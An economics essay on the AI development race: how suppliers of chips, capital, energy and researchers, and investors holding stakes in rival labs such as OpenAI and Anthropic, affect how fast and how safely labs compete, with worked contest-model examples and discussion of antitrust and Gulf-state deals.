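A supplier has reason to seek exclusivity if serving a second racer costs more than it adds to the total the racers will pay. Strong competition for customers, a hazard the racers take seriously and high production costs all make this more likely. If none of these applies, or nobody would believe a promise of exclusivity, the supplier does better by serving every racer.

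### Close races and settled races

It seems obvious that a supplier would want a close race, in which each racer is desperate for an advantage. Whether this is true depends on the contest function. Suppose A has a units of compute, B has b, and the supplier has q units to sell to one of them. In the ratio contest, the difference between A's chance of winning if A gets the supply and its chance if B does is

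(a + q)/(a + b + q) − a/(a + b + q) = q/(a + b + q).

The result is the same for B and depends only on the racers' total compute, not on who is ahead. A large enough delivery can put even a distant follower in front, so the leader will pay as much to prevent this as it would in a close race.

In other contests, an input multiplies a racer's odds of winning by a fixed factor, as each month of lead does in Gan's contest function. The next table shows the most the supplier could charge either racer if its rival would otherwise get the supply. The prize is 100, the racers have 2 units of compute between them, and the supply either adds 3 units to the buyer's compute or multiplies the buyer's odds by four.

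| Leader's chance before the sale | Supply adds 3 units | Supply multiplies odds by four |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 60 |
| 90% | 60 | 28 |
| 99% | 60 | 4 |

The supplier has a reason to keep the race close if its product can widen or narrow a lead but can't easily overturn it. Suppose the leader's chance is 90 percent, the supply multiplies the buyer's odds by four, and the supplier will later have another batch to sell. If the first goes to the leader, the leader's chance rises to 97 percent and the next batch is worth only 9. If it goes to the follower, the leader's chance falls to 69 percent and the next batch is worth 54. The supplier could give the follower a large discount now and still come out ahead. (This simple calculation assumes that the racers don't take the second sale into account when they bid for the first.)

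The earlier results on subsidies suggest that a discount for a follower may be bad for safety if capable systems are much harder to make safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* cites partnerships between cloud companies and individual AI developers as examples of customers getting different terms, so a supplier could favour a follower without a new kind of contract.

A supplier that expects only one more sale has no such reason to help the follower. One that also owns part of the leading lab may prefer that the leader stay well ahead. If close races lead developers to cut safety, as they do in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a supplier has to weigh the extra sales from a close race against the added danger to itself.

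### The supplier's own risk and its competitors

A supplier that would suffer in a catastrophe needs a higher price to make a sale worthwhile. In the first chip example, with L at 8, selling earns 2 more than withholding. If the supplier's expected loss from the sale were more than 2, it would withhold and still collect 8 from each racer.

If the supplier expects to lose more than 10 by selling the chips to B, it will withhold them even if nobody pays it to. B would pay only 10, so the sale would leave the supplier worse off. A and B both know this and ignore any threat to sell. A supplier that expects to lose less than 10 can make the threat credibly, and so can charge A for withholding the chips.

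Most suppliers probably have too little at stake for this. In the example with the hazard, a supplier that can't make threats receives 25 from each racer. It will serve both unless production costs and its own expected loss from each sale total more than 25.

Competition between suppliers weakens both their power and their restraint. Suppose a second supplier has equally good chips. A racer that pays one supplier to withhold chips from its rival gains nothing if the other sells to that rival. Competition also pushes the price of chips down towards their cost, and both racers buy them. A supplier that stopped selling because it feared a catastrophe would lose its profit without making the race much safer.

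Inferior competing suppliers have a smaller effect. In the contest for a prize of 100, suppose each racer could get weaker chips elsewhere for almost nothing, adding 1 unit of compute instead of 3. The better chips would then raise a racer's chance from 50 to 67 percent, so the supplier could charge each racer about 17 instead of 30. Hart and Tirole find that even a supplier that has merged with one firm will supply that firm's rival if a costlier supplier could do so. It offers the rival the same amount as the costlier supplier would, at a slightly lower price, because if it refused, the rival would buy from the other supplier anyway.

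Economists have studied similar choices in the arms trade. *The Economics of the International Arms Trade* (Levine, Sen and Smith) models competing suppliers that care about both sales income and what recipients do with the weapons. *The Arms Trade and Arms Control* (Levine and Smith, 1995) uses a similar model to evaluate a cartel that would tax arms exports and distribute the proceeds to the recipients. Competition removes a chip supplier's power to withhold chips, and a cartel could in principle restore it. But each member would be tempted to sell more than its share, and a supplier outside the cartel could take the cartel's customers.

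### Arms sales to both sides

Suppliers sometimes serve both sides of a conflict. Vesperoni collects cases from the late Middle Ages onwards in which opponents bought weapons, mercenaries, financial instruments or oil from the same source. He argues that such sales point to a profit motive, because a politically motivated supplier would help only the side it preferred. But a government might also arm both sides for a political reason, such as to prevent either from winning. The cases show that the behaviour in his model occurs, but not how common it is, because he selected cases in which both sides bought from one supplier.

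Ferrali and Londregan's *Hawks and Vultures* uses data on the international arms trade from 1950 to 2020 and compares French and American policy in detail. It distinguishes "vultures", exporters that give more weight to income, from "hawks", which give more weight to strategy. One of its indicators is whether a country supplies both sides of a conflict. The paper finds that exporters differ in how they balance income and strategy. A single theory of suppliers is therefore unlikely to fit every chip company, cloud provider and government investor.

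Beppu (2023), in *Diffusion of war through arms trade*, finds that significant quantities of weapons go to other countries after a ceasefire. This supports the idea that arms suppliers look for new buyers when old ones stop fighting. Chip companies have an even wider choice of other customers than arms suppliers do.

The comparison with weapons is also limited because a lab would buy chips even if it had no rivals, to serve its customers. Selling chips to two competing labs may therefore be ordinary business, whereas selling weapons to both sides of a war suggests that the dealer cares mainly about profit. Only a price or condition that depends on the rivalry would be evidence of supplier arbitrage, and outsiders rarely see the contracts.

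States that export arms can openly attach political conditions to their sales. A chip company that asked a lab to pay it not to supply a rival would probably face a challenge under competition law. The largest payments in the model by Jehiel and colleagues may therefore be available mainly to governments that control exports, while companies have to rely on subtler means, such as delivery dates and discounts.

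Arms dealers and chip companies also face different dangers. Malizard and Pietri observe in *Trading Arms* that people who sell arms risk conflict and robbery, since the buyer may turn the weapons on them. An arms dealer can reduce this risk by choosing its customers carefully, but a chip company can't protect itself from a shared hazard in the same way, because a racer it has refused to supply may cause the catastrophe with another company's chips.

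## Investors who own stakes in several racers

A chip company keeps its margin whoever wins the race, but an investor's return depends on the racers' profits. In the spending contest for a prize of R, two racers together keep 0.50R after costs, three keep 0.33R and five keep 0.20R, and suppliers collect the rest. An investor who owns a tenth of every racer, including any newcomer, therefore earns less when another one enters. That investor doesn't care which racer wins, and would like all of them to spend less.

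### Counting a rival's profits

*Common ownership* means that one investor holds stakes in several competing firms. In the standard theory, managers who serve such owners value each dollar of a rival's profit as w dollars of their own. The firms compete as usual at w = 0 and act as one firm at w = 1. In the spending contest, a racer behaves as if the prize were worth (1 − w)R, because winning takes the prize from rivals whose losses it partly counts as its own. With two racers and a prize of 100, each spends 25 at w = 0, 18.75 at w = 0.25 and nothing at w = 1.

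Research differs from other spending because rivals can learn from it. Let w be the weight lab A gives to lab B's profits relative to its own. Suppose a project costs A 10 and brings in 12, but takes business worth 5 from B. A would go ahead at w = 0, but at w = 0.5 it values the project at 12 − 0.5 × 5 = 9.5 and drops it. A second project also costs A 10 and takes 5 from B, but it brings A only 9 and teaches B something worth 8. A would reject this project at w = 0, but at w = 0.5 it values the project at 9 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 10.5 and goes ahead.

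*Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2019) models overlapping ownership among firms whose research lowers their own costs and, to some extent, those of their rivals. If little knowledge spills over, more overlap reduces both research and output. With larger spillovers, more overlap increases research but still reduces output, and with very large spillovers it increases both. In some highly concentrated markets, overlap never improves welfare, however large the spillovers.

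AI labs learn a lot from one another's releases, so shared owners might want more capability research. But the model leaves out the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every lab. That risk is a harmful spillover, and it gives shared owners a reason to hold capability research back. Safety research takes few customers from rival labs and can protect every lab, so shared owners should want labs to do more of it and publish it.

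Evidence from start-ups suggests that shared owners slow some firms more than others. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, use data on individual projects at drug start-ups and their venture capital investors. Investors with stakes in competing start-ups tend to hold back projects at the lagging one, give it less money or steer its research elsewhere, which avoids paying for the same work twice. In an AI race, the same behaviour would reduce the number of serious racers rather than slow the leader.

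### The racing hurdle with shared owners

Gan's paper has no shared owners, but the racing hurdle, the fall in hazard a lab requires before it accepts another month of delay, can easily include them. If one of N labs that are level in the race arrives a month sooner, it gains r from discounting and κ(N − 1)π/N from a better chance of the prize, and loses V/N to the added hazard. These are all proportions of what the lab expects to receive.

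Each rival also loses V/N, since a catastrophe would hit every lab. A rival gains nothing from discounting, because its own arrival date hasn't changed. Its chance of winning falls, because the first lab's gain comes equally from the N − 1 others, and each of them loses κπ/N as a result.

A lab that gives weight w to each rival's payoff stops speeding up when

r + κ(N − 1)π/N − V/N − w(N − 1)(V/N + κπ/N) = 0.

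Moving the terms in V to one side gives

[1 + w(N − 1)] · V/N = r + (1 − w)κ(N − 1)π/N,

and so the hurdle is

V = [Nr + (1 − w)κ(N − 1)π] / [1 + w(N − 1)].

In Gan's illustrative calibration for three labs, Nr is 0.75 percent a month and κ(N − 1)π is 7.5 percent. The hurdle is 8.25 percent at w = 0. At w = 0.25 it falls to (0.75 + 0.75 × 7.5)/1.5 = 4.25 percent. At w = 1 the contest term is zero and the hurdle is 0.75/3 = 0.25 percent, the same as under a common rule for all labs.

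Shared ownership therefore works in two ways. Taking the prize from a rival is worth less, which lowers the numerator from 8.25 to 6.375 at w = 0.25. Each lab also counts more of the harm its speed does, which lowers the hurdle the rest of the way to 4.25. Gan's equations then give roughly these results:

| Weight w | Hurdle, percent a month | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
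|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.25 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 0.05 | 7.2 | 29% | 21 months | 68% |
| 0.1 | 6.25 | 19% | 24 months | 62% |
| 0.25 | 4.25 | 7% | 30 months | 46% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2% | 40 months | 28% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even small weights matter here, but their effect looks large because the calibration assumes a 75 percent risk and a contest strong enough to make labs race anyway. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the hurdle starts at only about 1.7 percent a month, and a weight of 0.25 lowers it to about 1.0 percent. The formula also assumes that all three labs move at the same pace, but judging by the drug start-ups, a shared owner might prefer to hold back the two that are behind.

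### Investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic

Venture capital firms used to back only one company in a new field, because investing in a direct competitor counted as a conflict of interest. Sound Ventures, the talent manager Guy Oseary's firm, already owned a stake in OpenAI when it wanted to invest in Anthropic around 2023, and it asked both chief executives for permission, according to *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

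OpenAI tried to preserve the old norm against investors backing competing companies. When it raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, it asked investors not to back five other companies, including Anthropic and xAI, according to press reports at the time. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later said under oath that there was no general ban, but that investors with access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose it if they made more than passive investments in competitors.

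The request did not stop investors for long. The investment firm Altimeter and Abu Dhabi's state-backed MGX both put money into that round and later backed Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reports that Sequoia, an OpenAI investor since 2021, was also preparing to invest in Anthropic by February 2026. WIRED counted about 90 investors with stakes in both labs in June 2026, and the data company PitchBook counted at least 95 in September.

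PitchBook lists roughly 230 investors in OpenAI and 300 in Anthropic. It lists 95 of them under both companies, or about 40 percent of OpenAI's investors. That figure is a share of the number of investors, not of money or votes. Some of the 95 bought their shares indirectly from employees or earlier investors. The sizes of most stakes are private, a gap that Cen and colleagues also acknowledge in their map of the industry.

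Many of the known stakes are small. *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (Shopifreaks, 2026) gives a range starting at 1 percent for the stakes of the venture firms Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Iconiq. By comparison, Accel owned 11.4 percent of Facebook when it went public and Benchmark owned 11 percent of Uber, and each firm had a partner on the company's board.

MGX is the clearest example of an investor with stakes in rival AI developers. In the first five months of 2026, it joined a $20 billion round at xAI, co-led rounds of $30 billion at Anthropic and $122 billion at OpenAI, and then joined a $65 billion round at Anthropic, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). These amounts are the totals from all investors in each round. MGX also bought Anthropic shares when the company went public in November. At the first day's closing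 price, its whole Anthropic stake showed a gain of about $20 billion, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*.

An investor with this portfolio has some reason to prefer a gentler race, since a customer who moves from Claude to ChatGPT mostly moves money from one of its holdings to another. But MGX has also bought a data centre company, Aligned, together with partners, and committed a further $5 billion to expand it. A slower race might raise the combined value of the labs and lower the demand for data centres. (As a state-backed fund, MGX may also have aims other than profit.)

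### Whether a stake changes a lab's decisions

Owning shares in two labs doesn't by itself make either lab slow down. Somebody who decides how fast a lab goes has to care about the shared investor's other holdings. In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), O'Brien and Salop suppose that managers serve their shareholders' whole portfolios, and give each shareholder as much weight as it has control. The weight on a rival's profit is then

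w = (sum of control × stake in the rival) / (sum of control × stake in the firm itself),

where both sums run over all the firm's shareholders.

Suppose two rival labs share some investors, each of whom owns the same percentage of both labs. A founder owns 20 percent of one lab and nothing in the other, and thousands of small shareholders own the remaining shares. Votes are proportional to shares unless stated otherwise.

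| Shared investors | Weight w |
|---|---|
| One with 10% | 0.20 |
| Twenty with 1% each | 0.05 |
| One with 2% | 0.01 |
| One with 10% but no votes | 0 |
| One with 10%, and no founder | close to 1 |

Twenty investors with 1 percent each together own as much of the lab as the founder, but their combined weight is only 0.05 because each has so little control. The last row shows a known weakness of the theory, which implies that an investor with 10 percent would decide almost everything if all the other stakes were tiny. That is hard to believe of a lab with a strong chief executive.

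Evidence from other industries is disputed. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) estimated in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* that overlapping shareholders made airline tickets 3 to 7 percent more expensive. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the same industry and concluded that common ownership had no such effect.

The theory predicts that Anthropic will give almost no weight to its rivals' profits. Seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so outside investors cannot outvote them. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, but their shares carry no votes (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), Anthropic rules out slowing down alone and claims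 it will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems improve their successors. A company that gave much weight to its rivals' profits would not plan this way, though founders could also slow down for reasons unrelated to shared investors.

Google's stake in Anthropic can still affect Google's own behaviour, even without votes. If Google's Gemini models take a dollar of profit from Anthropic, Google loses 13.4 cents as a shareholder. In Gan's race, if the three labs are level and equally valuable, placing a weight of 0.134 on one of Google's two rivals lowers Google's hurdle from 8.25 to about 6.8 percent a month. Only Google gets this reason to slow down, because Anthropic owns no comparable stake in Google and the third lab owns no stake in either. Amazon's incentive could become stronger, since converting all its notes into shares would raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.6 percent, but a cap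 on its holding prevents that for now.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the company sold $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each, and that they closed at $97.17. The company sold about 980 million shares, or roughly 7 percent of itself. It set aside up to a fifth of them for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

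Anthropic's listing should increase overlap in ownership, because any fund can now own its shares alongside those of Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. An index fund that tracks the whole market will hold all of them without anyone deciding to back rivals. Early investors can also sell, which would reduce overlap among the few who know the company well. Neither change affects the founders' majority of the votes.

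The sale also brought in more shareholders with mixed interests. Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC joined Google in a separate $26 billion purchase at the same price. Most of them sell chips or memory, so a less intense race might raise the value of their shares in Anthropic but reduce their sales.

Staff have the opposite incentive to a diversified fund. Cameron values Anthropic employees' options and other shares at more than $270 billion at the first day's close, more than Amazon's stake. This must be most of what many of them own, and it is worth most if Anthropic beats its rivals. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body set up to run the company once enough founders have left.

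### More money for every lab

If investors had kept to the old norm of backing only one competitor, some labs might have raised much less. Anthropic has raised more than $130 billion and OpenAI more than $180 billion, compared with about $20 billion for Uber before it went public. According to Bloomberg Law, both labs have turned to some of the same investors because they need so much capital. *Common Ownership and Startup Growth* (Eldar, Grennan and Waldock, 2020) finds that start-ups whose investors also back others in the same industry raise more money and fail less often.

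As with subsidies, the extra money speeds up the race only if labs were short of money. In Gan's model, labs with twice as much computing power would halve the share of it they put into research and go no faster.

Money that keeps another lab in the race has a larger effect. With separate owners, the hurdle is 5.0 percent a month for two labs and 8.25 percent for three. Shared ownership brings the three-lab hurdle down to 5.0 percent when the weight w is about 0.19. So if the third lab survives only because investors back several labs, those investors make the race gentler overall only if w is above about 0.19. The small, scattered stakes in the earlier table all give weights well below that.

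Investors lack control over the labs, but they could in principle slow one that goes too fast by refusing to fund it. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its listing, according to Mowshowitz, so a refusal would not constrain it soon. It might later, because the company has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power and will need more money.

### Secrets that pass through investors

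A shared investor can also learn things about one lab that would help another. In *Exposed*, Pahnke, McDonald, Wang and Hallen (2015) found that medical device start-ups linked to a competitor through a shared investor were less innovative, which they attribute to leaks. OpenAI's threat to cut off information suggests that it feared leaks too.

For Anthropic, the risk is greatest with the cloud companies. Customers who bought its models through cloud marketplaces accounted for about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In its prospectus, quoted by Lichtenberg, Anthropic says these sales give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". It also warns that they may gain insight into its operations that helps them compete with it.

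The effect on safety depends on what leaks. If every lab learned all the others' findings at once, Gan's hurdle would already be at its lowest, and shared owners would make no difference. A one-way leak helps the follower catch up, which makes the race closer. News of how far ahead a rival is, but not of its findings, could raise or lower the risk, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Labs that fear leaks may also tell investors less, including about dangers.

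### Antitrust law

Competition law would constrain any investor who tried to use shared ownership to slow the labs. The Clayton Act, an American antitrust law, forbids buying shares in a company if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. It exempts people who buy purely as an investment and don't use their votes to reduce competition, but these passive investors have the least effect on how fast a lab goes. The act also limits when one person can sit on the boards of two competitors. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, so if an investor carried promises to slow down from one lab to another, the investor and the labs could all be liable.

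Acting for a good cause may not protect investors from legal liability. In 2024, Texas and other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they used their stakes in competing coal companies to cut coal production in the name of climate goals. The managers denied it, but in August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. A fund that pressed several AI labs to cut capability research would risk a similar claim.

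Regulators have worried, more conventionally, that the AI investments might weaken competition. Lina Khan opened an inquiry into the cloud companies' deals when she was head of the Federal Trade Commission. In November 2026 she said that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had feared. For regulators, a weight above zero is a problem, because owners who want labs to compete less on speed will usually want them to compete less on price too.

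Gan suggests treating standards for safety and the pace of research separately from agreements on prices or output. American guidance already judges some joint research and standard-setting by its overall effects instead of banning it outright. An open standard on safety or pace would apply to every lab that signed it, whoever its shareholders were, and the authorities could check that it didn't cover prices.

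## Who supplies capital, energy, chips and researchers, and to whom

The models of selling to rivals imply that a supplier has the most power if it has few competitors, if it can easily switch from one racer to another, and if racers can check what their rivals receive. It also matters how fast supply can grow, because a shortage that ends soon doesn't keep prices high for long. The four supplies compare as follows:

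| | Sellers | How fast supply can grow | How easily it moves between racers | How visible a transfer is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | One dominant designer and a few alternatives | Fast, until factories are full | Easily if rented, slowly once installed | Big sites are visible, their users often aren't |
| Capital | Many, but few with tens of billions to spare | Within months | Easily until somebody invests it | Large funding rounds are public, many stakes are private |
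| Energy | Few in any one place | Over years | Hardly at all over long distances | High |
| Researchers | Thousands, no two alike | Over years | Within weeks | The move is public, the knowledge isn't |

### Chips

Nvidia has a near monopoly on AI computing, according to *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026). Its chip sales rose about 65 percent in 2025, to more than $200 billion. Google and Amazon are among its largest customers, but they also compete with it by designing their own AI chips. Anthropic uses chips from all three companies, so one supplier's refusal to sell would hurt it less than Nvidia's refusal would hurt a lab that had no other supplier.

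There is less choice of supplier further upstream. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures advanced chips for all three designers, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines that TSMC uses. Despite having few competitors, both companies are badly placed to exploit competition between labs, because they sell to other suppliers and have little control over which lab ends up using a particular chip.

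Nvidia would like to sell chips to every buyer, but the US government decides whether it can. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, observes that the United States has a monopoly on only one of AI's main ingredients, the design of advanced chips. By requiring export licences, the US government can use that monopoly to bargain with other countries. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* recommends using this bargaining power to win concessions from Gulf states that want chips.

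Chips therefore offer a lot of room for arbitrage, but mostly to Washington. Like any seller of restraint, it has the weakness that buyers may doubt its promises. The Biden administration issued worldwide chip controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce them, and formally withdrew most of them in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Washington also adopted a policy of letting Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that these sales help China develop better models. An American lab that had made concessions in return for a ban on chip sales to China could not have counted on the ban to last.

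### Capital

Four American companies, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, more than four times what they spent in 2023. They can pay for much of this from their own profits, but even they borrow heavily. Labs without such a parent company need outside money. Alexander cites a JP Morgan forecast that companies will issue $1.5 trillion of debt for AI over five years.

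Lenders care even less than shareholders about who wins, because they get the same interest as long as the borrower survives.

Money can also arrive quickly. *AI infrastructure rises from niche to global asset class* (Khan, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, proposed a pool of funding for AI infrastructure to six global finance companies, and none turned him down. The pool came to $500 billion. Nvidia stood to benefit, since it sells chips that new data centres need.

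The Gulf states are the largest foreign source of spare capital. Their sovereign wealth funds manage over $5 trillion, and the region sent $313 billion abroad in 2024. Even if all $313 billion had gone into AI, it would have covered less than half of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

An investor can easily fund several racers, as Abu Dhabi's MGX has done, but it can't charge a lab's rivals much for refusing to fund that lab, because they know the lab can usually find another backer among the many investors and lenders available. This leaves little room for arbitrage in capital. There would be more if markets fell and only a few state funds could still spend tens of billions at short notice.

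### Energy

The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November 2026 it projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, which implies growth of about 16 percent a year. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase.

Grid capacity limits this growth. The agency says that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support. Its *Energy and AI* report (2025) estimated that building a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and that about a fifth of planned data centre projects were at risk of delay.

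A rough calculation shows why a seller with power available today can charge a high price. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours, which costs about $0.5 billion at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. Alexander puts the cost of building a gigawatt of capacity at $10–20 billion or more. If the owner has already bought $15 billion of equipment that will last five years, a year without electricity wastes about $3 billion of it. The owner would do better to pay several times the normal price for that year's electricity than to wait.

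In practice, the price stays below that because a lab can build elsewhere or install its own gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis. Many utilities also have to charge similar customers the same rates, so they can't make two labs bid against each other.

Very little electricity moves between racers in different countries, and China and the United States each generate nearly all of their own. But a data centre with a grid connection can change tenants, so its owner has more choice among racers than the power company does. Large data centres are hard to hide because satellite images show their substations and cooling equipment, though not who is renting the machines.

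Energy sellers therefore have moderate room for arbitrage, almost all of it local. They can raise their prices, and the owner of one of the few sites with power can choose between labs. But no power producer can offer to keep electricity from China in return for payment from an American lab, or the reverse.

### Researchers

Unlike capital, energy and chips, researchers choose where they go. They may care about who wins the race and how safely they win, as well as about pay.

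Pay for researchers can be very high. In 2025, when Meta was hiring for a new superintelligence lab, OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people got such offers. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta and then accepted about $250 million. These offers went to individuals whom several labs wanted at once, so they are a poor guide to ordinary salaries.

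People don't choose where to work on pay alone, however. The venture firm SignalFire found in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of its staff two years after hiring them, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Researchers can also refuse to work for a lab they consider careless. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2024 after saying publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety.

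Researchers also take knowledge with them. A batch of chips can go to only one lab, but when a researcher moves from lab A to lab B, A loses that person's future work and both labs have what the person knew. A move from the leader to a follower therefore narrows the gap between them by more than the loss of one employee would. California, where several of the leading labs are based, doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. Trade secret law forbids departing researchers to take files, but they still remember which experiments failed.

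Some researchers leave one racer to start another, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. In most of the models, adding a racer makes the race more dangerous.

A whole workforce can also bargain together. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within days. The threat worked because Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them, and it changed who controlled the company.

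Researchers move more slowly between China and the United States. MacroPolo, a former research group on China's economy, tracked the researchers who wrote the top fifth of papers at a leading AI conference. In 2022, 47 percent of them had a first degree from China and 18 percent from the United States. Between 2019 and 2022, the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent, while the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 percent.

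That change probably came mostly from China training many more good researchers and fewer of them leaving, rather than from researchers going home. The Carnegie Endowment looked up 100 Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 still were.

Visa rules affect this flow, but mostly for researchers below the very top. In September 2025 the US government imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, if the worker was abroad. That is small next to a $250 million pay package, but it is a lot for a university or start-up hiring a recent graduate. The next month, China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers that doesn't require a job offer.

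A few hundred leading researchers probably have more room for arbitrage than any other private supplier. Labs can't quickly train replacements, and researchers can change jobs within weeks, often after a counter-offer from their current employer. But they can't openly work for both sides, and governments can stop them from crossing borders, so they have much less room for arbitrage between the two countries than between two labs in San Francisco.

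### What the Gulf states give and get

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar can supply both capital and energy. They have money to invest, cheap electricity, and land where a central government can approve large projects quickly. Each has a state-backed AI company: G42 in the UAE, with MGX as the main investor; Humain in Saudi Arabia; and Qai, which Qatar's sovereign wealth fund launched in December 2025. G42 and Humain also develop language models, but they are far behind the leading labs, so for now they matter more as suppliers than as racers.

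The Gulf states plan much more data centre capacity than they have built. At the end of 2024 the region had about one gigawatt finished or under construction, mostly for ordinary cloud computing. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had about 40 percent each and Qatar had 10 percent. In May 2025 Abu Dhabi announced a five-gigawatt campus. At full power it would use 44 terawatt-hours a year, about 9 percent of what all the world's data centres used in 2025. OpenAI and its partners are to have one gigawatt of the campus, called Stargate UAE, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that xAI and Humain plan a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia.

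In return, the Gulf states get chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). Humain said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the approval covered about 6 percent of that. The UAE's agreement reportedly allows it to import 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 (Middle East AI News, *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*). If that is right, most chips sent to the UAE will belong to other companies, many of them American.

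Since July 2026, the UAE's government and approved companies have not needed licences for advanced chips. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, lists G42 and its subsidiary Core42 among the companies that benefit, along with American companies that operate in the UAE, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI. Chip exports to Saudi Arabia and Qatar still need a licence.

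The official reasons for this upgrade have little to do with AI. The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cites the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy find it unclear what the United States got in return (*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, 2026).

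The Gulf states also need security in order to sell anything. After the war with Iran began in February 2026, Iran retaliated against American-operated data centres in the region. Unless someone protects the site, a lab choosing between Abu Dhabi and Texas will now weigh Abu Dhabi's cheaper power against the risk of missile attacks.

The Gulf states also compete with one another. They have no common policy on AI, so a lab that dislikes Abu Dhabi's terms can ask Riyadh for better ones. Shared investment funds and infrastructure, which Soliman has argued for, would give the Gulf states more bargaining power.

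### G42's break with China

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of Abu Dhabi's ruler, formed G42 in 2018. The company used to work with both the US and China, and it bought Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies such as ByteDance. In 2024 the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE on condition that G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board.

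Under the July 2026 rule, G42 and Core42 can receive chips without a licence only if they become American companies by April 2027, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Like a merger with one racer, a change of nationality is a stronger guarantee than a contract, because it would put G42 under American law and give it more to lose if it dealt with China again.

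G42's break with China didn't extend to the UAE as a whole. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud still had a presence there when the chip deals began, and KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* cites a source who said that organised smuggling of AI chips to China ran through Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund, reportedly took over the fund that held G42's Chinese investments. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, invested directly in a Chinese racer, Zhipu (now Z.AI), in a 2024 funding round.

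CEPA doubts that Washington can police such conditions, because the responsible agency has too little staff and money. The United States should be willing to offer less in return for a promise that nobody can check.

### Whether the Gulf states are hedging

One view is that the Gulf states are hedging by keeping useful ties with both the United States and China so that neither can dictate terms. Chinese cloud companies in the UAE and Saudi money in Z.AI fit this view. The American Security Project, a think tank, argues that broad chip controls pushed the region towards China and gave Beijing influence there. The Gulf states can also turn to Europe. The UAE and France have announced a joint campus in France worth €30–50 billion, and PubAffairs Bruxelles describes European firms as a way for Gulf monarchies to diversify.

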